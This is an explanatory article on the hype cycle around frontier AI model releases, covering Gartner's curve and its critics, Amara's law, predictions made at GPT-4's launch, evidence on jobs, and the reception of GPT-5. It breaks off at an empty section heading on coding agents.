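# Frontier AI Model Releases: Hype, Expectations and the Pace of Adoption

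## What is a hype cycle, and how does a model release start one?

AI companies release new versions of their most capable systems several times a year, and the public reaction tends to be similar each time. For example, on 14 March 2023 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and then answers questions, writes prose and produces computer code. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the qualifying test for American lawyers, scoring around the top tenth of candidates, while its predecessor had scored near the bottom tenth. In a demonstration, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, photographed a website sketched by hand in a notebook, and the model wrote the code for a working page. Paying subscribers could use GPT-4 the same day. Press coverage focused on the exam results, and complaints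 followed almost at once. Researchers objected that OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size or its training data, and users collected its factual errors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on launch day that the model was flawed and seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it.

GPT-4 was at that time a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. A model loses this status as better ones appear. A release is the date a company makes a new model available or, if access stays restricted, the date it announces the model to the public. Announcements count because companies sometimes show a system long before they sell it. OpenAI published clips from its video generator Sora in February 2024 and let a small group of testers try it, but did not open it to subscribers until December, so for ten months almost none of the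 people arguing about Sora had used it.

From here on, "hype" means expectations stated more strongly than the evidence at the time supports. A hyped claim may still come true later, which is one reason arguments about it last so long.

### Gartner's curve

The best-known chart of how such expectations change comes from Gartner, an American technology research and advisory firm. Its analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first version in 1995 for a one-off report. Clients liked the chart, and Gartner turned it into an annual publication. By 2018 the firm was publishing around 100 of these charts a year, covering about 1,900 technologies, according to *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018), a paper that models the curve mathematically.

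Each chart plots expectations against time as a single line, and Gartner's analysts place technologies at points along it. The line begins at the innovation trigger, a possible breakthrough that draws publicity, often before there is a usable product to buy. Early success stories then carry the technology to the peak of inflated expectations, where a few firms do well with it and many fail. As trials disappoint, interest drops into the trough of disillusionment and some suppliers go out of business. On the slope of enlightenment, buyers work out what the technology is good for while suppliers release second and third versions. Mainstream adoption takes off at the plateau of productivity.

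Gartner builds this curve by adding two others. A bell-shaped curve shows expectations, which rise and collapse. An S-shaped curve shows the technology's maturity, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Their sum rises sharply, falls, and then climbs gently. Fenn and her Gartner colleague Mark Raskino attribute the bell curve to human habits, including a love of novelty, social contagion and a reliance on rules of thumb.

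Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or video, has moved through the hype cycle quickly. Gartner put it at the peak in 2023, and by 2025 it was in the trough, according to *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner’s AI hype*, a year-by-year tally by the software company Pragmatic Coders. Gartner's figures from that summer, reported in BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025), show that the average company had spent about $1.9 million on generative AI the year before, yet fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, to a mixed reception.

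In its public account, *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), published in July, Gartner assesses the technologies within generative AI separately. It ranks large language models as the most mature and expects assistants such as ChatGPT to reach the plateau "soon". Pragmatic Coders had projected slower progress for generative AI as a whole, putting it in the late trough in 2026 and on the early slope in 2027.

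### Whether a release has a cycle of its own

The points on Gartner's curve represent technologies, and GPT-4 was a product, so it is unclear whether a model release starts a hype cycle. *Sora is Incredible and Scary* (2024), a study of public reactions to OpenAI's video generator, leaves open whether Sora might go through its own sharp peak and crash, whether it might be one more innovation inside the larger cycle of generative AI, or whether there might be several peaks and troughs that fit no standard curve.

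Most frontier model releases seem better understood as part of a larger hype cycle. ChatGPT had already drawn worldwide attention in November 2022, four months before GPT-4, and each later model added to existing expectations. Frequent releases could also delay the fall in expectations. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, suggests that continuous innovation and regular product improvements may have sustained interest in generative AI, citing venture capital investment that kept growing through 2025 and into 2026. Investment is weak evidence here, though, because investors respond to hype as well as to results.

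The timing of frontier releases also fits the hype cycle awkwardly. In the standard picture, most of the boom and bust happens before many people have adopted the technology. GPT-4 was on sale the day OpenAI announced it, so high hopes, heavy use and disappointment could all begin in the same week.

### What the critics found

The simplest objection to the hype cycle is that it is not a cycle, because nothing on the line returns to its starting point. The name matters mostly because it implies that what falls will rise again. Gartner does not quite claim this. In a Gartner talk on generative AI's entry into the trough, the speaker conceded that some technologies never come out.

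*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, an August 2024 article in *The Economist*, traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go all the way from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. Many others spread widely without going through this cycle. These estimates depend on how the newspaper's staff defined excitement, but they agree with an earlier review of Gartner's charts since 2000 by the investor Michael Mullany, who found that few technologies had followed an identifiable hype cycle. Most of the important technologies had not appeared on the charts early in their spread.

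Academic tests have also found fault with the hype cycle. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) reviewed the firm's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They then checked three of them against outside data: tidal power, photovoltaic generation, and a type of power station that turns coal into gas before burning it. They measured visibility by counting news articles and user interest by counting search requests. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the approach, and urged Gartner to adopt a mathematical model to quantify its analysis. Three technologies from one industry are too few to judge a chart that covers hundreds. The criticism of the method applies more widely, because a placement based on an analyst's judgement is very hard for anyone else to check.

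Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports. They kept the idea of hype but proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of a technology's life cycle. Such tests are difficult because Gartner changes the names on its charts, which makes a technology hard to track over time. In 2024, for instance, it dropped "operational AI systems" from its AI chart because it had merged the entry into "AI engineering" (Gartner, 2024).

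The chart's vertical axis mostly reflects attention on the left, but something closer to usefulness on the right, where the plateau is one of "productivity". The single line therefore hides that a technology at the bottom of the trough may well work better than it did at the peak. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025), a history of an earlier wave of AI, also distinguishes these two underlying curves. It argues that their interaction should determine the size and speed of the boom and bust, but that researchers have barely worked out how they are related.

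Several different mechanisms can also produce the same shape. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) derives a hype-like curve from a small model of how the impact of scientific research grows, and notes that the chart's popularity with corporate clients seemed to substitute for proof. *Opinion formation dynamics* models only the social side, in which people influence one another and quickly turn against a technology that falls short of their expectations. *Mirage of maturity* (Akiyama, Long and Yoshida, 2026) goes furthest, showing that social dynamics alone can generate the entire pattern, including the recovery. If that is right, a slump and recovery in opinion about AI would be weak evidence about whether the models had improved.

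Gartner defends the chart on practical grounds, as a "sound source of insight" for managing the deployment of a technology. It suggests that clients read the chart according to their appetite for risk. A bold company may move early and accept that some bets fail, while a moderate one waits for a sound comparison of costs and benefits. Gartner also publishes a separate table that grades each technology by its eventual benefit and the years left until mainstream adoption, which partly answers the complaint about the axis. In 2024 generative AI got the top grade for benefit, "transformational", just as enthusiasm was starting to fade. This approach is reasonable for a guide to how other buyers feel. Fenn and Raskino's book *Mastering the Hype Cycle* went further, and the review *A model for picking technology winners?* describes it as offering top managers a proven way to anticipate innovation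 in their industry. The tests above do not support that claim. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reports that some scholars of technology class the model as a "folk theory". The label seems fair, because the model describes a familiar experience but cannot predict when it will happen.

### Amara's law

Amara's law expresses the same idea more briefly and is older than Gartner's chart. It holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an American engineer and forecaster who ran the Institute for the Future, a research group in California. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but nobody seems to have found its first printing. Paul Saffo, a forecaster who worked under Amara from 1984, told the science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of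 innovation in the short term but…*, that he thought it was in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. He added that Amara regarded the saying as an observation and was uncomfortable with having a law named after him. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider had published a similar "modern maxim" in 1965, about what people expect from one year and from five or ten.

Ridley estimates that people expect too much of an innovation for the first ten years and get it about right at fifteen. His cases include the internet, which the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. The timing is a guess, and the cases are biased because every one is a technology that succeeded or that Ridley expected to succeed. *The Economist* estimates that most technologies in the trough stay there, so the law seems to describe successful technologies well but to be a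 poor way to predict which ones will succeed. The law also has no set date for the end of the short run, so early disappointment with a new AI model is consistent with it whether or not the model turns out to matter.

### Four curves

Keeping capability, expectation, use and effect separate clears up much of the confusion around model releases. Capability is what a model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Expectation is what people believe it does or will do. Use covers both adoption, the share of people or firms that use the tool at all in a given period, and intensity, how much of their working time or tasks it takes up. Effect is what changes because of the use, such as output, costs or jobs. Effects can come decades after capability. Ridley notes that inventors had perfected the electric bulb, the dynamo and the motor by 1885, but that factories changed only in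 the early decades of the twentieth century.

Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who each work 40 hours a week, 4,000 hours in all, and spend most of that time writing letters. A company releases a model that drafts letters much better than the last one, and clerks using it do in one hour what used to take two. The proportional gain in weekly output is then the number of hours clerks spend using the model that week, divided by 4,000.

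| | Before the release | One month after | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: test letters drafted correctly | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Expectation: share of letters the manager thinks the tool will take over within a year | 5% | 50% | 15% |
| Adoption: clerks who use it | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Intensity: hours a week per user | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Effect: gain in output | 0 | 0.125% | 12% |

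The model's capability jumps on release day and then stays the same. The manager's expectations jump with it, but the insurer's output barely changes at first because ten clerks are trying the tool for half an hour a week. A year later, the model is no better, but its effect on output is almost a hundred times larger. The manager is still disappointed, having expected the tool to handle half the letters. A survey of managers that week would place the tool in the trough of the hype cycle, even though it was having its most productive month so far.

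Surveys often report two of these curves, adoption and expectations, in one sentence. Gartner (2026) reported in October that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and that more than 60% expected to do so within two years. But Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

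## What was predicted when GPT-4 came out, and how have the predictions fared?

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI had faced smaller versions of the same argument before GPT-4. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but released only a much smaller model because it feared malicious uses, according to *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019). The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that general readers were amazed and worried, while academic specialists in language processing mostly complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get press coverage. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and published the full version that November, by which time, as OpenAI acknowledged, others had released larger models. The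 academics had a point about the secrecy, but they badly underestimated a method that OpenAI was about to scale up.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. OpenAI gave access to a limited group of testers. Synced (2020) collected demonstrations they posted, including a recipe creator, an advertisement generator and a writer of comedy sketches. Most people who had an opinion about GPT-3 had only seen other people's best results. Some commentators even suggested that the model was showing self-awareness. Altman replied on Twitter that the hype was "way too much". In the longer wording that Mind Matters (2020) reprinted, he also said that GPT-3 had serious weaknesses and "sometimes makes very silly mistakes".

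ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was a much smaller technical step. It was a free chat window on top of GPT-3.5, a model that had finished training months earlier. Use and expectations still jumped that week, and the public response surprised almost everyone. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, noted in a March 2023 report that ChatGPT had passed a million users in five days, which they called the fastest start by any company. They compared the chat window to the move from typed commands to Windows, which brought personal computers to people who would never have learned the commands.

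### The launch of GPT-4

By January 2023, people were guessing about the next model. One tweet claimed that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, nearly 600 times as many as GPT-3, and would make ChatGPT "look like a toy". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports that Altman called such figures "complete bullshit". At an event in San Francisco that month, he complained that people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be", because they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and OpenAI did not have one. Kahn (2023), covering the launch for *Fortune*, reports that remark but also quotes Altman's more enthusiastic colleague Ilya Sutskever, who described GPT-4 as the latest manifestation of "this magic".

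Guzman (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* that the model released on 14 March lacked some features people had speculated about, including making videos from text. GPT-4 could take in images, but at first OpenAI offered this only through Be My Eyes, an app for blind and partially sighted people. GPT-4 got top marks on college-level exams for American school students in subjects from mathematics to art history, but did poorly on both English exams. Outsiders who later rechecked its bar exam score put it lower than OpenAI had.

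Altman's launch-day warning that GPT-4 seems more impressive on first use than after longer use was also a prediction. It is plausible for a system that writes fluently and is sometimes wrong, since a new user notices the fluency at once and finds the errors only by checking. But OpenAI wrote in its announcement that day that the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation, and showed up only once a task was hard enough. So somebody who chatted with GPT-4 for ten minutes might overrate its reliability and underrate how much better it was than GPT-3.5.

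Businesses cared most about reliability. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual answers. Aaron Kalb, a co-founder of the data software company Alation, told Kahn that this improvement did not matter for people looking up things they did not already know, because the model would be appropriate for that use only once its error rate fell to that of an expert human analyst. He thought it was fine for marketing copy, since an editor would check the text. His was one of the more useful forecasts of the week because it concerned where people would adopt the model rather than how clever it was.

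### "Sparks" and the pause letter

Eight days after the launch, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a paper of about 150 pages on an early version of GPT-4. They concluded that the model could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete AGI. They tested it on problems they invented, which were unlikely to be in the training data, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams. When they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid with the laptop on top. They also recorded failures, mostly of planning. When they asked how many prime numbers lie between 150 and 250, the model answered 13, but when they asked it to list them, it correctly listed 18.

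The paper was more cautious than its title. Bubeck and colleagues admitted that their approach was informal and subjective. Outsiders could not repeat the tests, because the version of GPT-4 used was never public. The researchers also worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. They did show that a single model could handle law, code, medicine and puzzles without special preparation. But there was no agreed definition of AGI, so the claim that these abilities were a "spark" of it was hard to confirm or refute.

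The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, soon cited the paper in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, to support the statement that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to agree on safety rules that independent auditors could check. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the first 1,100 or so to sign, and the count eventually passed 31,000.

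In a *Fortune* article, Kahn (2023) noted that the letter did not define a model's power or explain how anyone would verify a pause. He also reported objections to it. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of the techniques behind modern AI, called the idea terrible, arguing that new applications were already helping people in education and health care and that only governments could enforce a halt. The linguist Emily Bender, whose own work the letter cites, thought it fed the hype its signatories claimed to be worried about, and that the harms lay in concentrated power and damage to the information people rely on. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, agreed that the letter fed the hype. He expected the real damage to come from existing models making mistakes once companies connected them to the internet, and did not expect mass unemployment or human extinction.

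No pause happened. That April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he presented this as the company's own schedule. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. The letter in effect predicted that laboratories would keep racing to build more powerful systems if nobody stopped them, and that has held up well. Its questions about whether to "automate away all the jobs" are harder to judge because the signatories gave no date or probability. For evidence on jobs, they cited a paper released days earlier.

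### What "exposure" meant

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) assessed the 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, an American government database that covers 1,016 occupations. The title is a pun on "general-purpose technology", economists' term for an invention, such as the steam engine, that spreads through the whole economy. The paper counted a task as "exposed" if a large language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. The four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, shared the labelling with people who had previously rated outputs for the company. GPT-4 labelled the tasks separately as a comparison.

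Each task got one of three labels. A task was directly exposed if a chatbot alone could halve the time. It was indirectly exposed if that would take extra software built around the model, and otherwise it was not exposed. The main measure gives directly exposed tasks full weight and indirectly exposed tasks half weight:

exposure = direct share + ½ × indirect share

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A chatbot alone could speed up two of them, and extra software could speed up another four. The occupation's direct exposure is 20% and its main score is 40%, which rises to 60% if the four software-dependent tasks count in full.

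On the main measure, 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on how raters counted software that did not yet exist. It was 3% when human raters counted only what the models of the day could do unaided, and 49% when they counted the extra software in full. The raters were also judging jobs they had mostly never done, and some results look odd. The paper mentions, for example, that barbers came out as fairly exposed. It also says that actual time savings would be smaller than its labels implied, and it makes no prediction about when anyone would develop or adopt such tools.

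Goldman Sachs published its estimate on 26 March. Hatzius and colleagues used the same database but classed 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity as open to automation by generative AI. They assumed that the technology could handle tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty, and excluded jobs done largely outdoors or by hand. They estimated that AI could automate a quarter of current work in the United States. The share was highest in office administration (46%) and legal work (44%), and construction (6%) was near the bottom. Under different assumptions about AI's abilities, the American figure ranged from about 15% to 35%. The worldwide estimate, adjusted for differences in industry, was 18% of all work, or the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs.

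"Equivalent" here means that if AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four people, that counts as one full-time job, although all four may still be employed. As a rule of thumb, the economists assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs with at least half of their tasks exposed, and assist them in jobs with 10% to 49% exposed. That put 7% of American jobs in the replaced group, 63% in the assisted group and 30% in neither. They also forecast that AI could eventually raise world output by 7%.

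Three days later the number was in the headlines without its qualifications. Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* (2023) said up to 300 million jobs "could be lost", though it explained further down that AI was more likely to complement most jobs. Faragher's headline, *Generative AI will ‘replace 300 million jobs’, says Goldman Sachs* (2023), changed "could" to "will". SHRM, the American association of personnel managers, published *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023). Goldman's own wording partly encouraged this coverage, because its summary refers to generative AI substituting for up to a fourth of current work. Goldman's web article about the report cautions that not all of the automated work will lead to layoffs.

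Exposure leads to job losses only after several further steps, any of which can fail. Take a firm of 100 accountants who spend half their hours on exposed tasks, and suppose a chatbot could halve the time those tasks take. That would free a quarter of all hours, so 75 people could do the same work. But the firm may never buy the tool. If it buys the tool and cuts its fees, clients may order a third more work, and it would need all 100 accountants again. Or it may keep everyone and spend the spare hours on more careful audits. Exposure shows that the 25% saving is technically possible, but it doesn't show which of these the firm will choose, or when.

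### The doubts of 2023 and 2024

Less than three months after the launch, Altman told an event held by an Indian newspaper that AI was "wildly overhyped in the short term". Fortune (2023) contrasted his remark with Nvidia's approach to a trillion-dollar valuation. The web analytics firm Similarweb then estimated that visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen 9.7% between May and June 2023, the first monthly drop since ChatGPT's release. Visits fell again in July and August, and some commentators concluded that the novelty had worn off. Other possible explanations were that schools and universities had closed for the summer, and that OpenAI had released an iPhone app in May whose users were not counted in the website figures. Traffic was growing again by the autumn, and in November OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users.

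Altman was still criticizing GPT-4 a year after its launch. *Sam Altman is over GPT-4* (Morris, 2024) quotes him saying that it "kind of sucks, relative to where we need to get to". He had reason to prepare the market for a newer model, so his remark is weak evidence about GPT-4 itself.

In 2024 investors began to ask whether anyone would earn back the money being spent on AI. That June David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, calculated that AI products would have to bring in $600 billion a year. He took the $150 billion a year that Nvidia was on course to earn from its chips, doubled it to cover the buildings and power that data centres also need, and doubled it again so that the companies renting the computers could make a normal profit. OpenAI's revenue was then about $3.4 billion a year. In the same month Goldman Sachs published a debate under the title *Gen AI: Too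 Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* Its head of equity research, Jim Covello, doubted that the technology could solve problems valuable enough to justify a trillion dollars of investment, while Joseph Briggs, one of the economists behind the 300 million figure, stood by his forecast of large gains. These arguments were about revenue and cost, and models could keep improving quickly and still disappoint the people who had paid for them.

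### What has happened to jobs

The mass job losses predicted in headlines have not happened. The best evidence on workers in general comes from Denmark, where *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links survey answers about chatbots to official records of pay and hours. The late-2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where effects should appear early, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and customer support staff. The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT arrived for people who had adopted chatbots and for similar people who had not. This removes fixed differences between the groups, but it can still mislead if the adopters' earnings or hours were already on a different trend.

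Two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, with estimates precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2% in either direction. This held even for daily chatbot users. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put average time savings at 3%, which helps explain why pay did not change. The work itself did change, with about 85% of chatbot users reporting that they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output. A small group of adopters moved into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. The records end in December 2024, so they predate most of the AI agents that companies now use.

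Young people have fared worse, and the newest evidence of this is American. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll processor, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. It ranks occupations into five groups, mainly by their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and tracks employment in each group by age. Total employment in the sample rose about 6% after November 2022, and even the most exposed group grew by 4%.

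Among workers aged 22 to 25, though, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11%, while in the other three it grew about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, a gap that was 15% in July 2025. The gap has opened mainly because firms hire fewer beginners, while the number of people leaving has changed little. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use AI as an aid. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

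In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists say they cannot yet tell whether AI is causing the gap. It remains when they exclude technology firms and control for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Earlier versions of the study led with estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring, first 13% and then 16%. The economists now lead with a plain comparison, which has turned out to be less sensitive to statistical choices.

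In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots were no more likely to show it than firms that had not. If chatbots were replacing beginners directly, adopting firms should have cut back more. The decline may therefore have another cause, such as a reversal of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. AI could still matter in ways this comparison would miss, for instance if firms stop recruiting because they expect to need fewer people soon, or if they lose customers to chatbots. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other studies with similar findings on young workers in the United States and Britain, but these correlations don't show which explanation is right.

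In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, a post for the central bank published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Departures also fell, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported heavy use of AI and other firms. Journal du Net nonetheless titled its article on the bank's figures *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* ("Remote workers are the first to be replaced by AI", 2026), and led with a 28% drop in junior hiring in office jobs. The article treated a fall in hiring as replacement, much as exposure had been treated in 2023.

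None of this refutes Goldman's forecast, mainly because it described what would happen over ten years following "widespread adoption" without dating that adoption. The exposure scores have been better at identifying affected occupations than at measuring losses. They picked out the occupations where young people's employment would diverge, but did not show that beginners would be hurt while older colleagues in the same jobs were largely spared.

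### Which capability forecasts are out of date

On capability, the cautious forecasts of 2023 have proved the least accurate. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations that relied more on science and critical thinking tended to be less exposed. They were describing the models of the time, but many readers took the finding as a guide to safe careers. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. Goldman's limit on the difficulty of tasks AI could do, level 4 out of 7, looks just as dated. Programming already ranked high on the 2023 lists, and AI improved at it quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in AI scores on software engineering tests from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. They also cite a 2025 study in which AI matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on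 a set of economically valuable tasks.

The planning failures described in *Sparks* have also become less common. From late 2024, OpenAI and its rivals sold models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. GPT-4 had needed to work this way to count primes correctly. The rumour about video was premature, as OpenAI opened Sora to subscribers 21 months after GPT-4 came out. Kalb's worry still applies. Models still invent facts, and where a firm can use them still depends heavily on whether it is practical for a person to check the output.

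This progress also makes the job studies harder to interpret. The American researchers still rank occupations mainly by GPT-4's 2023 ratings of what a language model could do. The models of 2026 can probably do much of the work in some occupations in the less exposed comparison group. If AI has begun to reduce hiring in those occupations too, the 19% gap understates its effect on young workers.

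## How were GPT-5 and the releases of 2026 received?

OpenAI released GPT-5 almost 29 months after GPT-4. The company had first hoped to release it in the summer of 2024, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 rollout proves product marketing still matters*. That December, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the project was late because it was stretching OpenAI's computing capacity. In February 2025, Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap. In April he postponed GPT-5 again and released o3 and o4-mini, two more of the step-by-step "reasoning" models that OpenAI had been selling since late 2024. Both topped the leaderboards, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By the time GPT-5 arrived, the people who followed AI most closely had been using reasoning models for months.

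### GPT-5's first week

Altman still promised a great deal. He advertised the launch with a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, and told journalists the day before that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic", as Fortune (2025) reported. By the launch on 7 August, according to Gizmodo, the claim had become "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". OpenAI's evidence showed GPT-5 beating the company's earlier models on tests of mathematics, coding and health, and on tasks from more than 40 occupations, but that does not mean it matched specialists in any of these fields.

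One chart in the GPT-5 livestream gave a lower score a taller bar than a higher one, which Altman later called a "mega chart screwup". Users then began posting GPT-5's mistakes in simple mathematics and geography. *ChatGPT users revolt over GPT-5 release*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes a complaint from a user who had asked for a map of North America with its countries, states and capitals and joked that the PhD-level expert must have cheated in geography. The errors were real, but people shared the funniest ones, and a drawn map tests ChatGPT's image generator more than its language model.

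A technical fault made the reception worse. GPT-5 was a collection of models, some of which answered at once while others took longer to reason, and software called a router chose between them for each question. The router broke on the first day and was down for hours, so "GPT-5 seemed way dumber", Altman wrote in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog. VentureBeat reported that for many users GPT-5 seemed to answer without reasoning by default. Many early reviewers were therefore judging GPT-5's weaker models.

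Users also could not go back to the older models. OpenAI had withdrawn eight of them from ChatGPT, including o3 and the popular GPT-4o, without any notice period, as Willison pointed out, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Some people complained that this had broken their working routines, and others missed GPT-4o's manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within a day, Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, doubled their usage limits and promised to show which model was answering. He also admitted that people were more attached to particular models than he had seen with earlier technologies.

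Press coverage was already mostly negative. Gizmodo called the rollout "a disaster" after about a day. On 12 August Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had "landed with a thud" despite strong benchmark scores and praise from early testers. The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee thought the launch might have jammed the "AI hype engine", according to The Week's *GPT-5*, though investors in other AI companies were mostly unconcerned. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University and a long-standing critic of large language models, said his work was done. He argued that no honest person could still believe that "pure scaling", or training ever larger models on more data, would lead to AGI.

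### Why GPT-5 felt like a small step

Most of these verdicts compared GPT-5 with the models it replaced, the newest of which were four months old. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, show how much the choice of comparison matters. The best AI score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to o3's 71.7% a year later, and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. That was a gain of about three points over o3, but about seventy over the best model of 2023. OpenAI has since stopped relying on this test, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training, so the exact figures are doubtful, but most of the gain clearly came before GPT-5.

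Later that month the research group Epoch AI compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 with their predecessors on several benchmarks and found that both had been major leaps. But OpenAI had released little between GPT-3 and GPT-4 apart from GPT-3.5. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, among others, and its rivals released models just as often.

Frequent releases therefore make progress look smaller without slowing it down. If OpenAI had held back o1 and o3 until August 2025, GPT-5 would probably have astonished people, but they would have spent the previous year with worse tools. The name also encouraged the wrong comparison, because people remembered the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and expected an equally large one from a single release. Rival models had also narrowed OpenAI's lead. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-5 scored slightly below Grok 4, which Musk's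 company xAI had released a month earlier.

The comparison with o3 also didn't reflect the experience of most ChatGPT users, who had never tried o3. Altman wrote that weekend that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These figures support OpenAI's account of what GPT-5 was for. The company had presented it as "one unified system" that would spare people a growing list of models, and Altman called the old menu a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). A working router lets beginners benefit from reasoning without knowing it exists. The loudest complaints tended to come from users who had learned the old menu and could no longer choose from it.

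Axios suggested another reason for the reaction. GPT-5 was at its best in coding, especially at turning an idea into a working website or app, and such results do not go viral as easily as pictures do.

None of this supports Altman's promise, because he had described the level GPT-5 had already reached, and people could check that in an afternoon, whatever they had used before. But those who treated the launch as proof that progress was stalling were wrong. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that week that the company was only starting to "scratch the surface" of what further training could add after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. His forecast held up much better than Marcus's declaration of victory, though Marcus could fairly reply that such training is not pure scaling.

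### Coding agents and the winter of 2025–26

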